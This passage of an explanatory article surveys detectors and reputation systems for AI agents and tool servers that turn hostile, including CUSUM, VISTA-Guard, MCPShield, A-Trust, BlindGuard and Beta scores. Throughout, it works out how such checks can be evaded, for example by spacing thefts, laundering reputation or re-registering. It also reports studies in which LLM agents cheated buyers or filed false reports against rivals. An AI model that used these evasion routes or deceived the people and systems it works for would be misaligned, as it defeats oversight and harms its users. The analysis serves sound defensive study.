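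Suppose a healthy accounting server gets 2 per cent of its answers wrong, and the company wants to know if that rises to 20 per cent. A wrong answer adds ln(0.20/0.02), or 2.30, to the score. A correct one subtracts 0.20, because ln(0.80/0.98) is −0.20. With a threshold of 5, a run of results might look like this:

| Call | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 2.30 |
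| 3–4 | Correct | 1.90 |
| 5 | Wrong | 4.20 |
| 6–8 | Correct | 3.59 |
| 9 | Wrong | 5.89 (alarm) |

Once the error rate has risen to 20 per cent, each call adds an average of 0.2 × 2.30 − 0.8 × 0.20, or about 0.30, to the score. The alarm takes about 17 calls, during which the server gives three or four wrong answers. If the error rate stays at 2 per cent, the detector raises a false alarm about once every 2,600 calls. Lowering the threshold to 2 would make every wrong answer set off the alarm. This would cut the average delay to five calls, but there would be a false alarm every 50 calls.

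The floor at zero prevents a source from earning leniency through a long record of correct answers. Without it, 500 correct answers would push the score to about −100, and the server could then give 46 wrong answers in a row before the company received an alert.

Mathematicians have since proved that, if both error rates are known, no method with as few false alarms as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) relies on this result for its rule on when an agent should stop reusing something in its memory.

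The score can also help the company decide what to recheck during the clean-up. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes the usual rule for dating a change, which is to go back to the last time the score was zero. In the table, that is the first call, so the company would recheck everything after it.

### A single theft

CUSUM is a poor defence against a source that needs to cheat only once. One false account number adds 2.30 to a score that is usually at or near zero, and the alarm goes off at 5. The theft would trigger it only if the server had also made at least two other mistakes recently.

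The score then falls back to zero after 12 correct answers. A hostile server that made no honest mistakes could therefore give one false answer in every 13 calls indefinitely without causing an alarm, although that is nearly four times the healthy error rate. More generally, if fewer than about 8 per cent of answers are wrong, the score tends to fall even after the change. *Many Steps into One* cites earlier work on this situation, where the delay in detecting the change can be longer than the usual wait for a false alarm.

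CUSUM is designed to find lasting changes. The entropy paper uses it to detect hostile prompts because it ignores brief spikes, but this also means it can miss a theft made in one large payment.

The standard version also gives every call the same weight, regardless of how much money is at stake, so a wrong postcode adds as much to the score as a wrong account number. Weighting errors by the amount at stake would help, but the company can't count an error until it knows the answer was wrong. It might not find out that it paid the wrong account until Harrow Paper sends a reminder weeks later.

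### Alarms without an answer key

Nobody marks most of an agent's results as right or wrong, so detectors often look for unusual behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to several signals from an agent's run, scoring each by how surprising it is. The monitors learn what is normal from healthy runs, so they need no examples of failure. The tests used four types of injected fault, none of which involved a hostile source trying to look normal.

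An alarm of this kind may not show which source is responsible. The same paper cites a study of failed agent runs in which automatic methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent.

A detector tuned on one model can also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM rule detected a scheduled change in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule based on a different signal detected 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

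Normal behaviour also changes over time, as *OpenEvoShield* (2026) points out, so a fixed detector gradually becomes less accurate. Continually updating the detector's baseline would address this, but a patient attacker could then change a source's behaviour so slowly that the detector accepts each step as normal.

### Testing a tool before using it

An agent can also check a tool by making a few trial calls before relying on it. TRUST-Bench, the benchmark from Yan and colleagues, tests how much these calls reveal when tools turn harmful only under a hidden combination of settings.

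The researchers started with 1,753 tasks from five existing test suites and wrote a hidden trigger for each. A trigger lists settings that must all be present, a second group from which at least one must be present, and safety settings that must be absent. The harmful version of the search tool, for example, also requires that the agent has turned citations off. Each harmful case has a matched safe control with the same task and interface but the missing safety settings restored. A detector therefore can't succeed just by recognising a suspicious task or tool.

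Two people reviewed every pair independently and agreed on whether to keep it 94.7 per cent of the time. The researchers repaired or dropped the doubtful ones, which left 1,970 episodes. Each episode contains three trial calls, a proposed final call and a label that says whether that call is harmful. The trial calls do the following:

1. Record an ordinary response from the tool.
2. Check whether the tool returns the expected object, and whether the object's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, is consistent.
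3. Test in a sandbox whether the tool's behaviour stays consistent under altered conditions.

VISTA-Guard, the researchers' detector, condenses these calls into a short record. It counts warnings, wrong objects, large mismatches, probes that found something suspicious and signs that the tool had entered its triggered phase. For the final call, it counts settings that have a large effect, settings that switch safety checks off and settings that keep them on. The record also includes a summary of the risk from the trial calls:

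risk = 0.20 + 0.10 × triggered phases + 0.55 × suspicious probes + 0.15 × mismatches − 0.25 × wrong objects − 0.30 × warnings,

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A language model that the researchers trained on labelled episodes reads the whole record and gives a probability to each of two labels, "high risk" and "low risk". The final score is

*r* = *P*(high) / (*P*(high) + *P*(low)),

and the agent rejects the call if *r* reaches a threshold set on the training data.

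Surprisingly, the summary formula subtracts warnings and wrong objects, so they lower a tool's risk score. Yan and colleagues suggest that malicious tools may suppress the small irregularities of normal operation. In one of their examples, an honest tool reports a dropped connection, while the trial calls to its malicious twin are "too clean". In another, however, a malicious tool returns inconsistent checksums and causes two warnings. The formula gives that tool a risk of zero, since 0.20 − 0.60 is negative. The language model still rejected the call, with *r* at 0.562, because it received the separate counts as well as the summary.

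The benchmark mainly tests whether a detector can notice signs that a tool was malicious from the start. Some of the tools give inconsistent answers, and others are unnaturally free of faults. An attacker who had read the paper could fake a fault such as a dropped connection. Whoever took over the accounting server would not need to, because it had been a legitimate service for two years and would already have had a normal number of dropped connections.

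### Too trusting or too suspicious

A detector that rejects every call stops all attacks, and one that accepts every call never interrupts anybody. The researchers' metric, GuardedJoint, gives both of these a score of zero:

score = max(0, 100 − 2*A* − 1.5*R*).

*A* is the percentage of harmful calls accepted, and *R* is the percentage of harmless calls rejected. The scores in the table are averages over five groups of episodes, so some differ from the scores you would get by applying the formula to the overall rates. The last row is a single test.

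| Detector | Harmful calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 11.6% | 67.6 |
| VISTA-Guard with Meta CWM-32B | 5.2% | 40.4% | 39.0 |
| Simple word-frequency classifier on the same record | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, without training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |
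| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B, unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |

The lower score on unfamiliar tools came entirely from false alarms. VISTA-Guard accepted fewer harmful calls than before but rejected a quarter of the harmless ones. The simple classifier scored 50.3 on the same tools, ahead of the five other language models tried in VISTA-Guard. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the record organises the evidence.

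GPT-5.4 rejected about 80 per cent of harmless calls and still accepted more than a fifth of the harmful ones. It had seen no labelled examples, so a company that simply asks a capable model "is this call safe?" shouldn't expect a usable answer on this kind of attack.

The trial calls and the final call are much more useful as evidence together than separately. A version of VISTA-Guard based on Llama 3.1 8B rejected 89.0 per cent of harmless calls when given only the final call, 41.1 per cent when given only the trial calls, and 18.8 per cent when given both.

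The metric's weights don't suit every job. They make accepting a harmful call only a third worse than rejecting a harmless one. For a payment, rejecting a harmless call might cost a $4 telephone call, while accepting a harmful one could cost $8,000.

Yan and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work, but they tested harmful calls that a language model had rewritten to look more innocent. An early version of VISTA-Guard accepted 2 of 46 harmful calls before the rewriting and 8 of 46 afterwards. The later Qwen3-8B version did much better on the rewritten calls than on the originals, perhaps because the rewriting itself left traces. The rewriter never saw the detector's decisions. An attacker who could keep trying until a call passed would be a harder test.

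### Testing a tool again later

A test at installation can't reveal a change that happens next year. MCPShield, from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, therefore continues to check a server while the agent uses it:

1. Before the agent uses a server, it makes mock calls without real user data, and a language model judges whether the results fit the tool's description.
2. During each real call, the server's program runs in a restricted environment. The system blocks access to files and network addresses outside the permitted list and records what the program does.
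3. After enough calls to establish a baseline, a language model regularly compares recent behaviour with that baseline and looks for drift.

Zhou and colleagues tested 76 malicious servers with six models. On average, agents resisted 10.05 per cent of the attacks without MCPShield and 95.30 per cent with it. In the rug-pull tests, the mock calls caught between 2 and 55 per cent of attacks, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, they caught about 25 per cent, the restricted environment another 47 per cent and the later comparisons 18 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from limiting what a program could do and recording what it did, which works equally well against a program that has always behaved well before.

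The restricted environment requires the server to run on the user's own machine, so it would not detect a remote accounting server that changed one number in a reply. It might also have missed postmark-mcp, which ran locally but sent its blind copies through Postmark, an address that any email tool of this kind would be allowed to contact.

A simpler weakness is that the mock calls carry a flag identifying them. A hostile server that could read the flag could avoid detection by behaving well on those calls. The researchers list robustness against adaptive attackers as future work.

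MCPShield also wrongly flagged an average of 2.4 per cent of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini and 29.4 per cent with Qwen3-235B. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, the researchers tested no more than about 17 harmless servers.

Some attacks spread the harm over several calls that each look innocent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which keeps a separate summary of security-relevant events during a task and checks each proposed action against it. It reduced the success rate of one such attack from 100.0 to 8.3 per cent, and the agent still completed 94.4 per cent of its ordinary tasks. The attackers could watch the agent and adapt but had no access to the defence. A summary of the current task also contains nothing suspicious about a source that has behaved well until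 now.

### Judging messages by a model's attention

The purchasing agent sends messages, not code, so the company can't check whether a delivery arrived by running them in a sandbox. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, tried to detect bad messages from how a language model processes them. Their method, A-Trust, uses attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. A model has many attention "heads", which do this in parallel and can respond to different features of a text.

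The researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, some sound and the rest faulty in exactly one of six respects: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or quality of language. They gave the messages to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much attention each of its 32 heads paid to each message, averaged over the model's layers. Faulty messages generally received more attention, and different faults activated different heads. The researchers then trained six small classifiers, one for each kind of fault, on these 32 averages.

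A-Trust caught 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages in teams of agents under four kinds of attack. Directly asking a language model to rate the messages caught only 50 to 68 per cent. In runs without an attack, A-Trust flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages. It also worked when the agents ran on the stronger GPT-4o while Llama still did the scoring.

Factual accuracy, the category that matters most for a false account number, was the hardest to judge. On the researchers' own collection, the classifier for factual errors caught 91 per cent of them but flagged 33 per cent of the other messages. For uncertain cases, the researchers added a second model with access to Google Search. A search can help with a false claim about physics, but it is unlikely to show whether Harrow Paper's account ends in 4471.

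He and colleagues also had the system remove an agent when more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries looked bad. This caught every malicious agent in their tests and removed no honest ones. They argue that the message filter and these records would also expose an attacker that behaves well at first, but they didn't test one. The 80 per cent threshold makes this claim doubtful. An agent that sends one message per query could send 16 bad messages out of 20 and stay in the system. An agent that cheated once in 20 messages would have a rate of 5 per cent, lower than the share of messages that A-Trust flags when there is no attack.

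### Looking for the odd one out

Other detectors compare the agents in a team with each other. They represent the team as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each communication channel a line. BlindGuard, from Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, needs only examples of normal teamwork:

1. A language model converts each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
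2. BlindGuard combines this list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team.
3. During training, it adds random noise to some normal replies to create artificial "bad" agents, and learns to place these far from the normal ones.
4. In use, it gives each agent a score that rises as the agent becomes less similar to the others, and cuts off those with the highest scores.

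The researchers measured BlindGuard's accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious agent a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing, and a perfect detector would reach 100. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60 to 94 per cent. In one test of prompt injection in a star-shaped team, BlindGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 50.3 to 22.0 per cent.

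A competing detector, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled attacks and had an AUC of at least 93 per cent on the types of attack it was trained on. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memories, its AUC fell to between 60 and 64 per cent, while that of BlindGuard, which learns from normal behaviour, was between 73 and 79 per cent. BlindGuard's approach is therefore better for detecting a source that turns hostile in a new way.

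The tests were easier for BlindGuard than real use would be. The researchers compromised exactly three agents in every team and set the detector to flag exactly three. With the same setting, a team with no compromised agents would lose three honest members. The main tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to sound like the rest of the team.

Such an attacker could easily evade this kind of detector in the bookkeeping example, because the detector would treat "The delivery was complete on 4 March" almost the same whether or not the paper had arrived. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents a newer detector that scores individual tokens as well as whole messages, which might help with a changed date or digit. But it looks for departures from the theme of the conversation, and a false delivery report fits that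 theme.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let *π* be the share of cases that are attacks, *T* the share of attacks that the detector flags and *F* the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

*πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to a detector with an AUC of 87.9 per cent. If 2 per cent of sessions are attacks, its precision is only 7.6 per cent, or 12.2 false alarms for each attack it catches. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. If it catches the same share in 1,000 new sessions, it will flag 16 of the 20 attacks, along with about 195 false alarms that somebody will have to check.

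Published tests usually hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of their cases than they would in real life. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, between 16 and 86 per cent of cases were attacks or anomalies. None varied that share, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

The same researchers found that detectors can depend heavily on their training data. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. A monitor called AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, needed no training on either benchmark and reached an AUC of 93.0 per cent on the second. But at an attack rate of 2 per cent, only 9.6 per cent of its alarms would be for real attacks.

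Patient attackers strike so rarely that a detector raises far more false alarms for each attack it catches. If, as in the earlier example, 2 per cent of sources are patient attackers and each strikes once in 500 calls, one call in 25,000 is an attack. A detector that flags 80 per cent of attacks and 8 per cent of harmless calls, which is about as good as A-Trust, would raise 2,500 false alarms for every attack it caught. At 4 dollars to follow up each alarm, catching one attack would cost 10,000 dollars, more than the whole Harrow Paper invoice.

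The company can improve these odds by using the detector only on calls where attackers would profit. Suppose that one call in 100 involves a large payment and that attackers target only those calls. Each attacker then steals one large payment in five, and 0.4 per cent of all large payments are thefts. Among 1,000 large payments, the detector would catch about three of the four thefts and raise 80 false alarms, or about 25 for each theft caught.

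The company would do better to telephone the supplier about every payment than to call only after an alarm. For 1,000 payments of 8,000 dollars each, calling only after an alarm would save about 917 calls, worth 3,700 dollars. But the company would lose another 5,100 dollars on average to thefts that the detector missed and a call would have stopped. This assumes that the detector misses only a fifth of all thefts, which is probably too optimistic for a false account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice.

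## Reputation scores and how they are exploited

A company that uses dozens of sources can't investigate each one before every job, so it may sum up each source's track record in a single number, called a reputation score. It can use the score to decide which agent gets the next job, how much weight to give an agent's answer, or whether to check a payment. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that compute such scores for AI agents. It also mentions ERC-8004, a draft standard for posting and retrieving feedback on agents, and Amazon's AWS Marketplace, where customers can rate agent products.

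### Counting good and bad results

A common method is the Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. It assumes that a source has some fixed but unknown chance of giving a good result, and at first it treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *r* good results and *s* bad ones, the likely values follow a curve called a beta distribution, which gets narrower as evidence builds up. The score is the average of that distribution:

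score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A new source starts at 0.5, and one with 100 good results has a score of 101/102, or 0.99. If it then steals a payment, its score drops only to 0.98. The score falls below 0.5 only after 101 bad results. Old good results offset new bad ones, which CUSUM prevents by keeping its running sum from falling below zero.

The usual remedy is to forget old results gradually by multiplying both counts by a number such as 0.9 before adding each new result. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10, even 1,000 good results count as only 10, and the score can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. Seven bad results in a row then bring it below one half.

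Forgetting also erases bad conduct. After those seven bad results, a single good one lifts the score from 0.48 to 0.53, though returning to 0.90, close to the source's old score, takes about 30. Even a source that has done only harm for a long time needs just seven good results to get above one half.

### Gaming the count

An attacker who knows the formula can alternate between good and bad conduct. Under the forgetting rule above, a source can cheat on every third job without its score ever falling below 0.6.

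A hostile source can also save its betrayal for a valuable transaction. Suppose the accounting server handles 99 invoices of 50 dollars correctly and then diverts one of 8,000. Its score is 0.98, although it has stolen 62 per cent of the money. Weighting each result by the amount at stake would cut the score to 0.38 after the theft, but just before the theft the score would be at least 0.99 with either method.

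A source with a bad record can return under a new name. The Beta system gives newcomers a score of 0.5, so any source with a lower score gains by registering again. A platform can remove this advantage by giving newcomers the lowest score or charging them to join, but either measure penalizes honest newcomers for the misconduct of others.

Slow feedback also helps an attacker. The accounting server keeps its excellent score until Harrow Paper's reminder arrives, and it can steal from other suppliers in the meantime.

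### The last round

Suppose a provider and a customer both know they will trade exactly ten times. In the tenth trade, the provider has no future business to protect and will cheat if cheating pays. The customer can foresee this and won't trust the provider in the tenth trade, whatever happened in the ninth. Behaving well in the ninth therefore gains the provider nothing, so it will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth trade and so on, back to the first.

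Game theorists call this backward induction. It assumes that both sides reason perfectly and know each other's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson showed that without the second assumption, even a dishonest provider can gain from behaving well at first, so the betrayal comes near the end.

Something similar happens among people. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu's finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left the site. A company that gives its accounting provider three months' notice also creates a known end to the relationship, and it would be wise to check more payments during those months.

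Lei and colleagues simulated a market to test whether language models exploit reputation systems. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as a high-quality one made $6 instead of $4. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs up or down.

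In each round, the researchers also interviewed the sellers about their plans, without adding the interviews to the sellers' memories. When asked what they would do if this were the final round and the market were about to delete their reputations, every seller in all five runs said they would sell low-quality goods. When asked to imagine having many bad reviews, 63 per cent said they would take a new identity. Only 16 per cent planned to cheat while feedback was delayed.

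The 100 per cent figure describes answers to a hypothetical question, not actual cheating. The question offered two options and described one as maximising profit, which the sellers had been told was their sole objective. Their behaviour in the market was milder. About 13 per cent of the products sold were low-quality goods that the seller had advertised as high-quality.

This is surprisingly honest, because the buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. The ten sellers made about 1,234 dollars between them, but would have made 5,400 if they had cheated on every sale. When they did decide to cheat, their written reasoning focused on deception mostly in the last three rounds. GPT-4o is an old model, and a more capable one might have inferred sooner that the ratings had no effect.

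The researchers also tried letting sellers back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8 dollars. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and win the deposit. A seller caught cheating lost 2 dollars on the sale. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the 4 dollars from an honest sale when *p* is above one quarter. With deposits, the share of mis-sold products fell to 3 per cent.

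Lei and colleagues point out that a deposit deters cheating even in the last round, because a seller who cheats loses it immediately. But when the researchers told sellers about a price war, cheating was about as common as without deposits. For the accounting server, the deposit would have to exceed the largest payment the server could divert, and somebody would have to prove the theft.

### False reports

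A rating system also lets attackers harm their rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or shared a fishery. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and the system removed any reported agent.

Half of the agents were bad. In one version, the researchers created them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed false reports against competitors without being trained to. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because every agent benefits when somebody stops a rival from overfishing.

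Ye and Steinhardt then gave each reporter a Beta score, with a slightly higher starting value of two thirds. A small language model checked reports, and reporters' scores rose or fell depending on the result. The system gave less weight to reports from low-scoring reporters and eventually ignored them.

This rule allows what the researchers call reputation laundering, in which an agent mixes true reports with false ones to keep its influence. With one true report for every two false ones, its score settles at one third. Counting each false report as three doesn't solve the problem, because an agent whose reports are half false then settles at one quarter. The researchers therefore made the penalty grow with each false report, so the first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine and so on. An agent that keeps filing false reports then loses reputation however many true ones it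 adds.

The researchers compared five mechanisms in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of them. A harsher mechanism, which removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, did best in five combinations. In all five, the researchers had hinted at or openly ordered the abuse of reports. In another combination, the harsher mechanism did worse than removing agents at random, because it also punished good agents for honest mistakes.

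### When nobody knows which results were good

A reputation score depends on somebody deciding which results were good. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that can check each finished task, for example by comparing it with a known answer or testing code. The system combines failure, poor quality, failed checks, unsuitable skills and lateness into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. If an agent's average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, the system permanently stops giving it work.

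The researchers tested DART in a simulation with 19 honest agents and three attackers. The attackers behaved well until round 30 and then corrupted 100, 70 and 60 per cent of their work.

| Phase | Rounds | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1–29 | 100.0% |
| During the attack | 30–64 | 87.6% |
| After the attackers' removal | 65–150 | 99.8% |

DART removed the three attackers at 2, 11 and 20 rounds after they turned, starting with the most corrupt. Until then, it had given them nearly a normal share of the work. They made up 13.6 per cent of the original agents and received 12.4 per cent of the tasks in the first 50 rounds. About one task in eight failed during the attack, but DART stopped 99.3 per cent of the corrupted outputs from reaching later stages of the work.

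The attackers were not really long-trusted agents. When the fully corrupt attacker turned hostile, its reputation was 0.50, the neutral score that the researchers had given every agent at the start of an earlier experiment. The researchers also didn't test an attacker that knew the threshold. Such an attacker could corrupt three tasks in every five and keep its average at about 0.6, just low enough to stay in the system.

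A stricter threshold makes this harder but also removes some honest agents. In a separate simulation, Kumal and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.35 cut the average delay to 7.3 rounds but had a false removal rate of 13.2 per cent. Thresholds of 0.55 or more produced no false removals, but the delay rose to as much as 15.7 rounds. Averaging over more tasks also lengthened DART's delay, from 6.1 rounds with three tasks to 48.0 with 20.

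Many systems have no known correct answers to check their agents against. Zhang and colleagues study debates in which several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers into one. People see only the combined answer, so they can't tell how much each agent contributed. An attack can also make that answer wrong but plausible, and a system that rates agents by the group's apparent success would then reward the attackers along with the other agents.

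Weighting votes by reputation can help attackers. In one of the paper's examples, three attackers with good records place the centre of a circle at (3, 1), while seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1). If each attacker has a score of 0.95 and each honest agent, running on a weaker model, has 0.40, the wrong answer wins by 2.85 to 2.80.

The MiniRep system examines each answer before combining them. It measures how much the answers agree, without counting agents that run on the same model as independent, and uses a small language model to estimate whether each answer is correct. An agent with an excellent record can lose most of its influence if its current answer does badly on these checks.

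The researchers tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, under 112 attack conditions for each kind of task. On competition mathematics, MiniRep's average accuracy under attack was 62.0 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for the Beta system, the best of seven alternatives. Its lead on programming tasks was only 0.2 percentage points, and it did slightly worse than the Beta system on one of two measures for labelling emotions. In the eight programming conditions where attackers first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, by one to three points, and tied in two.

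Zhang and colleagues compared whole systems and didn't test the parts separately, so much of the improvement may come from checking the current answer rather than from better scorekeeping. Their agents never debated, because every method worked from the same stored answers. MiniRep also needs several agents to answer the same question, but the bookkeeping company has only one accounting server.

### Letting a model judge its peers

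A language model can also read its peers' past answers and decide for itself whom to trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits this into two steps. The model first sees only the peers' answers to five earlier questions and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives a new question, the peers' answers to it, and the profiles. In the harder tests, one of the four peers was always right and the other three were always wrong.

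They also tested cases where the reliable peer answers wrongly and a previously unreliable one answers correctly. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions.

| What the model had | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| Peers' answers but no history | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Profiles, and the reliable peer was right again | 96.7% | 85.6% |
| Profiles, but the reliable peer was now wrong | 46.7% | 81.1% |

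Gemini 3 Flash gained far more from the profiles than GPT-5-mini did, and lost far more when the trusted peer failed. Its accuracy was then almost 40 points lower than with no peers, so it must have given up many answers that it would have got right by itself. Five correct answers are also a very short record, for which the Beta system would give a peer a score of only 0.86.

The paper warns that models may rely too much on peers who later fail or come under an attacker's control. As a partial remedy, the researchers had the model consider its own independent answer alongside its peers' answers. On 40 difficult science questions where every peer was wrong, this raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek V3.2, from 45 to 65 per cent.

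A single judgement of trustworthiness can also hide the fact that a peer is pleasant to work with but often wrong. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose scoring factual reliability separately from cooperative behaviour. They add three more scores, for keeping to a role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. A low score for factual reliability, *F*, reduces the usable value of a behaviour score, *B*, to

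*B* × (1 − *C*(1 − *F*)),

where *C*, between 0 and 1, states how much good behaviour depends on getting the facts right. If *B* is 0.9, *F* is 0.2 and *C* is 0.8, the usable score is only 0.32. The system combines all five scores in a way that keeps the result close to the lowest, and withdraws an agent's permissions when the result falls below a limit. This would stop an agent from keeping its permissions through good manners alone. It doesn't solve the problem of telling competence from intent, because a patient attacker would score well on both facts and manners until the attack.

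The evidence for the proposal is a numerical simulation that uses assumed values and no language model. The simulated agent is factually right 90 per cent of the time for 80 steps, then only 30 per cent of the time, but stays just as agreeable. On average, the system withdrew the agent's permission 3.1 steps after the drop in accuracy.

That speed suggests that the combined score was probably already close to the limit of 0.55 before the agent turned hostile. The simulation counts each failure as three, so an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has a factual score of about 0.75, and three failures in a row would lower this only to about 0.64. If the combined score was that close to the limit, an honest agent could lose its permissions after a few unlucky results. The simulation also assumes that the system has some way to check facts.

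### What stricter rules cost honest sources

The table compares five ways of updating a Beta score. The first column assumes that a source turns hostile after 100 good results and that the company stops relying on it once its score falls below one half. The last column assumes an honest source that makes a mistake in one job out of 20.

| Rule | Bad results in a row before the cut-off | Cheating that can continue forever | Honest source's score after 1,000 jobs |
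|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Beta score | 101 | Every second job | 0.95 |
| Multiply old counts by 0.9 | 7 | Every third job | about 0.88 |
| Count each failure as three | 34 | Every fourth job | 0.86 |
| Do both | 3 | Every fifth job | about 0.82 |
| Escalating penalty (3, 6, 9...) | 8 | None | 0.20 |

If every bad result is a stolen payment of 8,000 dollars, the source could take 808,000 dollars under the standard score before it is cut off. Combining forgetting with triple penalties reduces this to 24,000 dollars. Both figures apply only if the company learns of each theft before it makes the next payment.

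The escalating penalty is the only rule here that eventually stops a source that spaces out its thefts. But it also lowers an honest source's score over time, because honest mistakes accumulate. An honest source would have a score of 0.68 after 100 jobs and 0.20 after 1,000, even though its work had not got worse. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. Letting old failures expire would protect honest sources, but an attacker could then wait for its own thefts to expire.

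Honest sources can also suffer from mistaken complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for marketplaces that see customers' complaints but can't check whether sellers' claims are true. If *D* is the rate of complaints and *r* is now the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, the seller loses

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

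from its reputation. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance *τ*, about 0.075 in their experiments, forgives the complaints that even an honest seller would receive.

With *λ* at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero. This is the opposite of the Beta system, where a long record softens the effect of each failure. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine trusted sellers' claims less closely, so fewer lies lead to complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed rather than measured how quickly this scrutiny declines. A seller who keeps complaints below the allowance also receives no penalty, although they describe their rule as robust to this kind of gaming.

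A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent connects the penalty with what it did. Under competitive pressure, language models acting as merchants invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, even when instructed to be honest. They invented far fewer when lying reduced their sales and a program prompted them to reconsider their behaviour whenever their score fell.

For the bookkeeping company, forgetting combined with triple penalties is probably the best of the five rules. It limits an unbroken run of thefts to three and leaves an honest source with a fairly good score. Since three honest mistakes in a row would also bring a source's score below one half, a low score should lead to a phone call before each payment rather than a permanent ban. None of the rules would prevent the first theft, so the company still needs a limit on unchecked payments, whatever the source's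 score.

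## Reaching correct decisions when some members are hostile

Hash checks, anomaly detectors and reputation scores are used to identify the source that has turned hostile, which is hardest when that source has a faultless record. A company can instead put the same question to several agents and combine their answers by a method that still works if a few of them lie. Such methods guard against what computer scientists call a Byzantine fault, in which a member of the system may do anything, including sending different false messages to different members.

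The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presented the problem as a story. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because a puzzle about dining philosophers had attracted more attention than it deserved. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that some Albanians might read the paper.

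### Three generals and one traitor

Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With a commander and two lieutenants, A and B, a single traitor makes this impossible. The table shows two situations that A can't tell apart.

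| Who is the traitor | What the commander tells A | What B says the commander told him | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Attack | Retreat | The commander ordered both to attack, and B is lying |
| The commander | Attack | Retreat | The commander gave them different orders, and B is telling the truth |

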